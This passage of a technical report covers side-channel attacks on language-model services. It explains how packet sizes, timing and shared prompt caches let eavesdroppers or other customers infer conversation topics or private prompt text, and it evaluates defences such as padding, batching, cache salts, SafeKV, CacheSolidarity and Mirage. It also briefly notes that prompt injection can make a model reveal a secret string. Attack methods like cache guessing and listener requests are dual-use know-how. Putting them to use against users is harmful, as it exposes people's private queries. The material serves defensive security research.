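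### Whisper Leak: recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may need only the topic of an answer, not its text. Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, is designed only to recognise one chosen topic.

The researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each version to each of 28 models 100 times. For background traffic, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They varied the spacing in the questions so that prompt caches wouldn't speed up repeated ones. Then they trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of training.

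Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. An attacker who flags more conversations usually gains recall and loses precision. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines the results for every possible flagging threshold into one score. A score of 100% means the classifier ranked every conversation about the topic above all the others. Random guessing would have scored about 50% in this test.

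The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The results for six of them show how sizes and timing contributed:

| Model | Tokens per message | AUPRC, sizes only | AUPRC, timing only | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo | 4.4 | 98.9% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
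| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For most models, packet sizes alone were enough. For Gemini, which sent many tokens per message, timing alone worked almost as well as size and timing together. These measurements predate the fixes several providers made in response.

### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Conversations about money laundering made up almost half of the test data but are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms there. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of conversations about the topic and 0.1% of all others. Among 100 conversations about the topic and a million others, it flags 20 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 2%.

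*Whisper Leak* projects that, with one target conversation for every 10,000 others, precision would be 100% at 20% recall for 17 models and at 50% recall for eight. Microsoft concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about a sensitive topic.

The test was too small to establish this. For four models, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of those collected, would produce exactly 10.5%, so "100%" seems to mean that the classifier raised none. Even then, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13%, which would reduce precision at 50% recall to about 4%. Microsoft describes the figures as projections that depend on limited data.

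A real attacker might also do better than the researchers. In a larger experiment with 121,111 conversations, the classifiers kept improving with more training data. An attacker could wait until a classifier had flagged several conversations by the same person.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

The researchers measured three defences. Batching sends several tokens in each message, and packet injection adds fake messages at random moments. They summarised the results for GPT-4o-mini, which was both highly exposed and difficult to protect:

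| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

They tested padding on real traffic and simulated the other two by altering recordings.

Batching tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk on most of the other highly exposed models. The researchers don't know why GPT-4o-mini was an exception. At 50 tokens a second, groups of five arrive ten times a second, which a reader would barely notice. However, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% on them. The simulations may overstate what batching achieves in practice, so a provider should test it on its own traffic.

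Packet injection also protected some models more than others. It reduced the score of attacks that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's service, but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Injection avoids delaying the real tokens, but padding had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini with much less extra traffic.

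Microsoft considers the risk that remains after padding no longer practical, although the attack still scored 92.9%. *Whisper Leak* doesn't give the precision for padded traffic when one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. In its main test, though, GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's service had a similar score of 93.4% without padding, and its projected precision at that rate and 20% recall was 1.5%, or about 65 false alarms for each correct one. This makes Microsoft's judgement plausible for mass surveillance, but it is less reassuring for someone an eavesdropper already suspects. With one conversation about the topic for every ten others, the same error rates would give a precision of about 94%.

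### Speculative decoding

Packets of constant size still leave timing, partly because of speculative decoding, a technique that makes language models faster:

1. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one.
3. The service keeps the tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, and the process continues from there.

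In a streamed answer, predictable passages arrive quickly and unusual ones slowly. Carlini and Nasr's attack uses only this variation in speed. On open-source systems, they could tell which of two known questions a user had asked almost every time, and could recognise topics such as medical advice with a precision above 90%. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or identify the user's language. They informed OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024. They note that the attack still works when a service has closed the token-length leak.

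Speculative decoding can also leak information through packet sizes. If a service sends all the tokens from one step together, a large packet shows that the small model guessed well. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked a server more than 1,500 miles away. They identified 77.6% of the questions from packet sizes when the model's answers varied little and 24% when the answers varied more, compared with 2% for random guessing. Using timing alone, they identified at most 14.4%, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server.

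These results suggest that hiding sizes is more urgent than hiding timing, but timing isn't always such a weak signal. Whisper Leak addressed an easier question, whether a conversation was about one topic, and timing alone gave a score above 80% for several models.

Padding each token to the same length doesn't stop the attack by Wei and colleagues, because the number of tokens per packet still varies. Accuracy remained above 50%. They also tested defences that change the whole packet, on three systems that draft tokens in different ways:

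| Defence | Accuracy on LADE | Accuracy on BiLD | Accuracy on REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 49% | 100% |
| Sending tokens only after every 20 steps | 9% | 11% | 52% |
| Random padding of 0 to 48 bytes | About 2% | About 2% | 27% |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

REST looks up its drafts in a store of earlier conversations, so its pattern of right and wrong guesses is very regular and harder to hide.

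Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes fully prevents attacks based on packet size but, according to Wei and colleagues, requires 230 times the original data. That figure counts only the text. When Cloudflare's 91 bytes of overhead are included, each packet grows about twelvefold, and a 600-token answer takes about 670 kilobytes, the size of a large photo on a web page. A provider that never accepts more than eight tokens per step could pad to 128 bytes instead, which would little more than double the traffic.

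### Hiding the timing as well

To hide timing, a server can hold finished tokens briefly and send one packet of fixed size at fixed intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. If no token is ready, it sends only padding. The eavesdropper then sees only how long the stream lasts. But tokens generated quickly have to wait for the next packet, so the user loses some of the speed that speculative decoding provides.

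*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) says that earlier constant-rate schemes add more than 100% extra traffic and calls them impractical. It argues that a system designed mainly for efficiency can't eliminate leakage, and that engineers should minimise it within a fixed budget. Engineers can use the capacity rule to set a target. For example, if the server extends every answer to one of four durations, the duration reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

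Sending short, sensitive answers whole may be simpler than streaming them. The server can pad the complete answer to one of a few sizes, and a sanitiser can check it before any of it appears on screen. The server still needs to round up the delay, because total response time can reveal the target language of a translation, as earlier research cited in *Whisper Leak* showed.

### Padding that ends at the application's server

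A provider's padding protects only the connection on which it sends the answer. When a chatbot runs on another company's model, as many do, the provider sends padded messages to the chatbot's server, which extracts the text and sends it to the user's browser in new messages. Unless the chatbot's developer pads these new messages too, whoever operates the user's wifi, such as a café, can see their unpadded sizes.

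Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common arrangements in *NetEcho* and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors run themselves. They tested the others by training a classifier to recognise ten medical topics. It identified the topic correctly 73% of the time for traffic from OpenAI's GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens. Accuracy was 92% for a chatbot built on GPT models with Next.js, a common web framework, because the chatbot sent tokens one at a time. Accuracy was also 92% in a simulation where the provider padded its answers but the chatbot didn't.

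These tests favoured the attacker, who had thousands of similar questions to train on and knew the ten possible topics. The comparison still shows that developers can undo a provider's protection without noticing.

OpenAI has padded API answers by default since August 2025. Developers can turn the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, and *Class*, a similar page for its Chat Completions interface. Leaving the padding on is sensible because it uses little extra bandwidth, but it doesn't protect the connection between the application and its users. Developers have to protect that connection themselves or use a service such as AI Gateway, and must make sure that their own server doesn't remove the padding.

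### Tests in 2026 and current defaults

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published recordings of 60,000 conversations with ten open models. They tried to identify which of six kinds of task a user had set, such as summarising or writing code. Guessing would be right 17% of the time:

| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
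|---|---|
| All features of the answer's packets | 67% |
| Everything except packet sizes | 59% |
| Everything except timing | 60% |
| Timing only | 55% |
| The user's request only | 52% |

The paper's summary gives a higher overall figure, 77%, which doesn't match its detailed results. With either figure, hiding only sizes or only timing left most of the leak. The request alone was revealing because a user who wants a summary usually pastes in a long text. The padding fields that providers have added cover only answers, so an application would have to pad requests separately.

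Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of agents working together. Without size information, a classifier identified which of ten task types the agents were doing in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. The order and timing of the agents' requests differed from task to task. Padding can't hide these differences, and a fixed sending rate would have to cover the agents' pauses as well as their answers.

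The models in this benchmark were small, ran on the researchers' own server and used no padding. The results therefore show which signals a defence has to cover, but not how well the padding of any commercial service works. For those services, the most recent evidence on defaults is as follows:

| Provider | Default protection | Date of fix or observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding in Workers AI and AI Gateway | March 2024 |
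| OpenAI | Padding in the API, which developers can turn off; batching and padding in ChatGPT | August 2025 for the API, October 2025 for ChatGPT |
| xAI | A fix that *Whisper Leak* doesn't describe | August 2025 |
| Mistral | A padding field, also called "p" | September 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | The same kind of padding as OpenAI's API | October 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google | Batching and padding in their chatbots, only batching in their APIs | October 2025 |
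| DeepSeek | None in its chatbot, batches of one to three tokens in its API | October 2025 |

Microsoft describes OpenAI's padding as random text of variable length, while OpenAI says the padding is meant to "normalize payload sizes". If the same text is sent many times, an eavesdropper can average out random padding to estimate the original sizes, but can't do this when every payload is padded to the same size.

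Developers can test an application by recording the traffic between server and browser while it streams a known text. If the packet sizes rise and fall with the token lengths, the padding is missing. If they don't match, developers can stream the same text a few hundred times and check whether the average packet sizes still reveal the token lengths.

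## Shared prompt caches between customers

If an AI service reuses stored computation between customers, one customer can learn something about another's prompt by sending requests and timing the replies. This does not require seeing the other customer's traffic, so padding answers to hide their length does not prevent it.

### What a prompt cache stores

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. For each token, it calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. A prompt cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for the shared part when a later prompt starts the same way. They take up far more space than the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, they come to about 128 kilobytes per token, or half a gigabyte for a prompt of 4,000 tokens.

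A prompt can reuse cached keys and values only where its start matches an earlier prompt, because a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, finds a match. vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and calculates a code for each block from its tokens and the previous block's code. A single different token therefore changes the code of its block and every later block.

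The *time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Most of it is spent on queueing and prefill, so it is shorter when the start of the prompt is already cached.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An email assistant builds a prompt from 1,600 tokens of standard instructions, a 2,240-token letter from the user's insurer and a 160-token question. The service prefills 10,000 tokens a second, and the network and other fixed delays add 100 milliseconds. Shortly after the service has processed this prompt, another customer sends one of the same length:

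| How the other customer's prompt starts | Tokens in the cache | Tokens to compute | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| With text nobody has sent recently | 0 | 4,000 | 500 ms |
| With the same instructions, then a different letter | 1,600 | 2,400 | 340 ms |
| With the same instructions and the same letter | 3,840 | 160 | 116 ms |

The other customer can infer from a reply after 116 milliseconds that somebody recently sent exactly this letter, but not who sent it, unless the letter names its recipient. The attacker must also guess the text well, which is easier because insurers send the same letter to many people and change only the names and numbers.

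If the attacker can only tell a match from a mismatch, each request reveals one bit. An attacker who can measure how many of the prompt's 250 blocks matched can distinguish 251 outcomes, or about 8 bits. Repeating a test doesn't help much, because the first request caches the attacker's own prompt and makes the next copy fast regardless. According to Sun and Xiao, providers keep the stored start of a prompt for about five minutes to 24 hours.

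Recovering unknown text takes many guesses. The attacker can have a language model suggest likely continuations, then test them one by one. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two attacks that needed 113 to 306 requests per token. At that rate, a 20-token sentence takes about 2,300 to 6,100 requests.

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured when the difference in delay is large enough to notice. The difference grows with the length of the shared start and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster hardware and busy servers. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. They also ran an automatic detector on three collections of chat prompts and found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts. A small language model could fill in the hidden details in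 23% to 53% of those prompts, so guessing is realistic for ordinary names and places, but much less so for a random password.

### Audits of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial providers for shared caches by measuring whether they responded faster to prompts whose start they had already processed than to new prompts. If a provider does so even when a different user sent the earlier prompt, it shares its cache between users.

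Network delays vary, so the comparison needs a statistical test. For every possible delay, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of shorter delays in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. The auditors counted a result only if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 delays in each set, the difference must be roughly 28 percentage points. This strict threshold makes false positives very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache that works only some of the time.

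The audit found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. Most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026).

Fahey then tested whether this separation survives when customers reach a provider through a gateway. OpenRouter, the gateway in the study, gives developers one interface to many companies' models. By default it forwards their requests under its own account, so a provider that keeps one cache per account puts all of OpenRouter's customers in the same one. In November and December 2025, Fahey sent pairs of random 4,096-token prompts that shared their first 95%, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker:

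| How requests reached the provider | OpenAI | Groq | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |
| Through OpenRouter's account | Shared in 4.8% of requests | Shared in all requests | Shared, according to the timing test |
| Through OpenRouter with the customer's own key | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |

The 4.8% at OpenAI is only about 12 requests out of 250, but thousands of random letters don't match by accident.

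For OpenAI and Groq, the evidence came from a field in their replies that gives the number of tokens read from the cache, so the attacker didn't need to rely on timing. Timing would have been a poor guide at Groq, where replies to cached prompts took longer on average than replies to uncached ones in the direct test with a single account (766 milliseconds against 460). A provider that wants to hide cache use therefore has to hide this field and the discount on the bill, as well as the delay. Fahey gives the discount as 90% for cached input to OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

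OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after receiving access. Its customers can protect themselves by supplying their own provider key, though they lose some convenience and OpenRouter's pricing. The same problem can affect any chatbot whose developer serves all its users through one account. The provider can't tell those users apart, so its protection doesn't extend to them, just as its padding doesn't extend past the application's server.

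### What separate caches cost

A provider can keep customers' cached prompts separate by adding a secret value for each customer, called a salt, when it calculates the code of a prompt's first block. Every later code depends on the first, so prompts with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. Each customer can still reuse cached work from their own earlier prompts, for example when a conversation continues.

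Separate caches make a server repeat work on text that several customers send. Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured a larger increase of 44% to 46% in the median delay on a 14-billion-parameter model. They also found that a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests a second, while one with a shared cache could handle more.

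The performance lost by separating caches depends on how much text customers have in common. In the three datasets that Chu and colleagues examined, reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%. When Pennas and colleagues tested users who repeated their own prompts but shared nothing with others, separate caches were about as fast as a shared one.

The right cache boundary depends on which users may see the same information. A company whose employees can all read the same manuals can use one cache for the whole organisation, but a public email assistant that serves thousands of strangers through one account needs a cache for each user. The provider can't set this boundary itself, so Sun and Xiao recommend that it accept a separation key from the application, which can identify the users.

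If a provider doesn't offer this, the developer can get a similar effect by placing a long random string, different for each user, between the standard instructions and the private text. In the invented example, everyone would still share the 1,600 tokens of instructions and save 160 milliseconds, but no other user's prompt could match past the instructions. The string has to stay secret, but the model can read it, so an injected instruction might make the model reveal it, whereas a salt stays outside the prompt.

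### Keeping part of the cache shared

Three research systems are designed to keep more of the savings by isolating text only when necessary, and each uses different criteria to determine when that is.

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, keeps each new block private until checks of its content find nothing sensitive. The server can then share the block with other customers. Simple patterns catch items such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious cases, and the main model checks any that the small one can't classify confidently. The checks run in the background, so they don't delay the answer. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches and successful defence against more than 94% of test attacks on average.

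Content checks miss information that identifies someone only in context. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description, their version missed sentences such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". SafeKV can make a block private again if its use looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues describe the warning sign as hits from unusually many users in one passage and from unusually few in another.

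CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, ignores content and records who created each block:

1. A user sends the insurer's letter, and the server marks the new blocks as hers.
2. Someone else sends a prompt with the same instructions but a different letter. The server reuses the shared blocks and flags the last of them.
3. A third user sends the same instructions and a guess at the first letter. Reuse stops at the flagged block, so a correct guess is no faster than a wrong one.

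The system can't protect a secret in a prompt's first block, or one that an attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the text around it. Together, these gaps exposed about 4% of test prompts. The first token arrived up to 30% sooner than with separate caches, and average performance stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. Tracking the blocks added 0.007 milliseconds per request.

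Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, counts how many new continuations each user sends after the same sensitive start to a prompt, because an attacker who is guessing has to try many. By default, the first gets a normal reply. If a second follows soon afterwards, Mirage puts that start into "lockdown" for that user and delays the whole answer so that it looks like one the server had to compute from scratch. The server still uses the cache, and uses the time it saves to handle other requests.

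With Llama 3 8B, the first token took 150 milliseconds to arrive on an ordinary first visit and 418 milliseconds during an attack. On public prompts, Mirage increased the median delay by at most 1.5%, and under heavy load it handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. One published attack succeeded 92.4% of the time against an unprotected 14-billion-parameter model and 0.2% of the time against Mirage.

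The default limit seems very low for honest users. Under the published rule, a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record within a minute would trigger the delay, but the test of ordinary users covered only a first visit. Mirage also counts each signed-in user separately, so an attacker with ten accounts would presumably get ten undelayed guesses.

| Defence | Measured cost or benefit | What can still leak between users |
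|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | First token 2% to 46% later than with full sharing | Nothing through the cache |
| SafeKV | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Private text that the checks miss |
| CacheSolidarity | First token up to 30% sooner than with separate caches | Secrets in the first block, and lucky first guesses |
| Mirage | About 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches under heavy load | The first guess from each account |

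The groups used different models, prompts and hardware, so the benefits in the table don't show which system is fastest. Pennas and colleagues compared CacheSolidarity with SafeKV directly and found SafeKV slower. But in most of their tests, SafeKV's checking model shared a graphics processor with the main model, and the gap was much smaller when the checking model had its own.

### Where the saved time goes

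Sun and Xiao argue that delaying the reply to a guess isn't enough to hide a match, because a match also speeds up the requests waiting behind it. Servers generally process requests in order and start the next as soon as they have capacity. If reusing the cached start of a prompt saves 70 milliseconds of work, every request behind it finishes about 70 milliseconds sooner.

An attacker can exploit this with extra requests, which Sun and Xiao call listeners:

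1. The attacker sends a few short requests, then the guess, then more short requests, all within a fraction of a second.
2. The server skips the work for the guess if its text is in the cache.
3. The attacker ignores the reply to the guess and checks how early the requests behind it finish.

The listener requests contain only new text, so a defence that tracks sensitive prompt beginnings would not delay them. On an otherwise idle server, a 1,024-token cache match made all 16 listener requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

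Sun and Xiao measure success as the share of cached texts that the attacker calls cached, minus the share of uncached texts that the attacker wrongly calls cached. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. When they replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on a server at up to half its capacity, an attacker making a single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. For 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity, an attacker using the delay of the guess itself scored no more than 0.19.

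That difference is a problem for CacheSolidarity, which can switch off its protection on busy servers because the delays there seem too irregular to exploit. The irregularity hides a match from an attacker who times only the guess, but not from one who uses listeners. Even with the protection always on, the first match between two users could be detected with a score of 0.98. The flags also leak information, because whether reuse stops at a block depends on what other people have sent.

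Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but their argument appears to apply to it. Mirage delays the reply to a guess while the server still moves on to the next request at full speed, which is what listeners detect. Mirage's proof covers the timing of replies to guesses, but not the attacker's other requests. It also holds only if Mirage has recognised the start of the prompt as sensitive and its delays imitate uncached replies well enough.

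Random delays added to every reply would work only if they were very long. The average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time the listeners gained, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, to bring the score down to 0.1 on an idle server.

**Any speed-up a customer gets from other people's text also reveals that someone sent it.** Sun and Xiao prove that if delays range over at most R seconds, k other customers have sent the text and the provider tolerates a score of ε, then sharing can shorten a customer's average delay by at most R × k × ε. With a range of one second, one other customer and a tolerated score of 0.01, she can gain at most 10 milliseconds. If 100 customers have sent the same text, the limit rises to the full second and no longer restricts anything. A provider can thus share a popular set of instructions while revealing little about any one customer, but it can't share a letter that only one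 person has sent without revealing more about that person.

If the provider tolerates no leak at all, only the provider can keep the savings. The provider would have to release every reply when it would have appeared without sharing, and could use the idle time to save electricity. Since the provider can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add a margin to every step in which a match might have occurred. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a busy server, these margins use up the saving from one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

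The researchers tested no commercial service, and their method can only check whether a text the attacker already has is in the cache. It also needs a short window in which no other request disturbs the queue. False alarms are a problem, as they were for Whisper Leak. When one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, the researchers can guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results are correct. The attack is most useful to someone with a short list of candidates, such as an employer who wants to know which of four internal documents an employee has just given to an assistant. In a comparable test with four passages and a known question time, the attack picked the right passage in 85% to 97% of cases.

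### Default settings

Pennas and colleagues summarise how widely each service shares its cache by default:

| Service or software | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone in an organisation |
| Anthropic | Everyone in a workspace, which is a subdivision of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Everyone using the same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Everyone using the same account |
| Google Vertex AI | Everyone in a project |
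| vLLM | Everyone using the server, unless requests carry a salt |

Anthropic used to separate caches only by organisation. Separating them this way protects companies from each other and keeps most of the speed gained from caching, since prompts from the same company are the most likely to start the same way. It doesn't protect an application's users from each other if the application runs on a single account. OpenAI lets developers send a cache key with each request, but Fahey points out that the key only influences which server handles the request. Two users with different keys can still end up on the same server and share its cache.

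vLLM gained its salt after researchers reported the leak as CVE-2025-46570. Using it is optional. A fail-safe version would refuse to share anything between requests that carry no label, though installations with a single trusted group of users would then be slower until someone set one.

### What confidential computing hides

Separate caches protect customers from each other, but whoever runs the servers can still read the prompts and the stored computation. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. It runs the model in a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the operator's other software, and encrypts data that leaves the chip for ordinary memory. A request proceeds roughly as follows:

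1. The processor produces a signed statement identifying the software that is running in the protected area. This is called attestation.
2. The user's device checks the signature and compares the software with a version it trusts.
3. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can read it.
4. The model writes the answer there, and the answer leaves in encrypted form.

If the hardware works as intended and the approved software keeps no readable logs, the operator never sees the text. But the operator still carries every user's encrypted messages and can record their sizes and timing, as a café owner can for people on the café's wifi. It can also see how many requests each user sends and how long the processors are busy. Streamed answers from a protected area therefore need the same padding as any others.

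The cache can also leak prompts if the protected area shares one cache between users, because the operator can open an ordinary account and test guesses like any other customer. The operator can use listeners more effectively than other customers can, because it can hold back everyone else's requests until the test is finished. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but slows responses as much as it does elsewhere.

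Large caches may also have to move from the protected memory to ordinary memory or disks. Encryption hides their contents but not how much space they take. With Llama 3.1 8B, each 16-token block fills about 2 megabytes, so an operator who can see the space used by one prompt can calculate its length to within 16 tokens. The software can hide the length by reserving the same amount of space for every prompt, or by rounding up to a few fixed sizes, but short prompts then use much more space than they need.

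## What secure-by-design guidance and law require

Most of the protections described so far were added after researchers reported a leak, and several still work only if a customer or developer finds the right setting. Since 2023, security agencies have asked software makers to choose safe settings before release. Their advice covers AI products, but much of it is too general to help a developer decide whether, for example, a chat page may load images.

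### Moving the burden from the customer to the maker

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies published a paper on how companies should build software. CISA linked it to a complaint in the US National Cybersecurity Strategy that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* reproduces the expanded October 2023 version, which explicitly applies to makers of AI systems.

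In this version, a product is *secure by design* if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against attackers seeking access to devices, data or connected systems. It is *secure by default* if it withstands the most common attacks as delivered, without extra charges or steps for the user. It should also make customers aware that departing from the safe settings is risky. CISA and its partners extend Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by holding the maker responsible for the outcome.

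The agencies are especially critical of "hardening guides", the instructions some makers publish instead of shipping safe settings. Customers may not find or understand such a guide, or may lack the staff to follow it. Several measures in the earlier cases depended on similar documentation. Slack tells developers which two fields turn off link previews, and Anthropic advises developers with sensitive data to restrict `web_fetch`. In both cases, a developer who hasn't read the page gets the riskier behaviour.

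The agencies also ask makers to remove a whole class of flaw rather than fix a single instance. They describe a maker that fixes one sanitisation flaw, after which researchers find other paths through the code that lack the fix. Copilot had this problem when its address check covered the first request but not the second, and again when Bing could relay data a year after Teams had done so.

But their definition of secure by default covers only the most prevalent threats. Image leaks clearly qualify because they have affected so many chatbots, but a maker could argue that packet-size attacks aren't prevalent enough, since the public evidence for them comes from researchers.

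### What the guidance for AI products asks

The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* apply these principles to AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published them in November 2023, and 23 organisations endorsed them (CISA, 2023). The guidelines are voluntary and aimed mainly at companies that host a model or use one through an API.

NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* recommend making the most secure setting the only option where possible. If users need a choice, the default should protect against common threats, and riskier capabilities should require the user's consent. Developers should restrict what an AI component can do when it changes files or sends output to external systems. The guidelines also recommend handling generated content according to the sensitivity of the data that went into it, similar to how FIDES uses labels.

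RAND, a US research organisation, offers more specific controls in a 2026 guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*. It has a short baseline list and a longer list in an appendix. The difference matters for a public chatbot. In RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for systems in operation, the table for external products includes input filtering but no check on the format of the output. It doesn't limit the model's own network access either, although the table for internal tools does. RAND adds both controls for external products in the longer list:

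| | NCSC's guidelines | RAND's baseline for external products | RAND's longer list for external products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output handling | Guardrails on output if necessary | No specific control | A specified format, checked by deterministic code, and a check for sensitive data |
| Outbound traffic | Restrictions on sending output to external systems | Firewalls, gateways and separate network segments | The same, plus limits on the model's network access |
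| Isolation of customers | Separate environments for sensitive data | Separate credentials for each application, with minimum privileges | The same |
| Default settings | The most secure option, with consent for riskier capabilities | Hardening standards for servers and APIs | The same |

None of these entries explicitly requires separate prompt caches. An application can have its own credentials and still share one cache among all its users.

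OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes unsafe output in its 2025 list for language model applications. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before it reaches other components. The entry compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because a prompt can control what the model writes. The Copilot leaks fit this description well.

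OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 3 August, based partly on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Improper output handling fell from fifth in 2025 to last. Developers still shouldn't neglect it. An image leak involves prompt injection, disclosure and poor output handling at once, so its place in the list depends partly on how someone classifies it. Cleaning the output is still the easiest fix.

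OWASP's separate list for agents has the same complication. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of its first category, "Agent Goal Hijack", which concerns how the attacker took control. A developer focused only on preventing hijacking could miss the image filter and the permitted Teams address through which the data left. The list also introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The summary in Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* includes the warning most relevant to separating customers, that agents reuse state and memory across tenants. To guard against tool misuse, the security vendor Fidelis Security recommends a sandbox with an egress allowlist.

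The UK government also has a voluntary code of practice for AI security. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as a baseline for various kinds of AI system and as the basis for TS 104 223, a specification from the European standards body ETSI.

### Where a reader has to infer side channels

NCSC's guidelines don't mention side channels. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which covers the design and operation of AI systems, mentions them once, in the design part, as a reason to protect computer rooms with badges, guards and cameras. Those measures can keep someone from attaching a measuring device to a server, but they can't stop a café owner from recording packet sizes or a customer from timing replies.

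Developers therefore have to work out what the general advice means for observed channels:

- RAND asks for encryption in transit. A service can meet this in full while its packet sizes reveal the topic of a conversation.
- NCSC advises against giving a potential attacker unnecessary detail in outputs. This could apply to the field that reports how many tokens came from a cache.
- RAND's longer list limits how many requests one source can send, to prevent overload. The limit would also slow an attacker who needs more than 100 guesses per token, but not one who tests a single document.

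Intel's advice from 2019 is more useful here, although it concerns ordinary software. Intel advised developers to avoid sharing resources between users where they can, and to make the time and steps a program takes independent of secret data. A shared prompt cache breaks the first rule, and the program that opened a web page once per unpaid claim broke the second.

Intel also recommends recording every known side channel with the reason for fixing or accepting it, and reviewing that decision when the hardware, software or deployment changes. An AI developer could also review it after a model update, since the NCSC notes that a new model or prompt can change a system's behaviour and should count as a new version. A different model provider may have different cache rules, and a new connector may display the same text differently.

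### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this compulsory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite it in support of security throughout a product's life. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", broadly meaning hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network.

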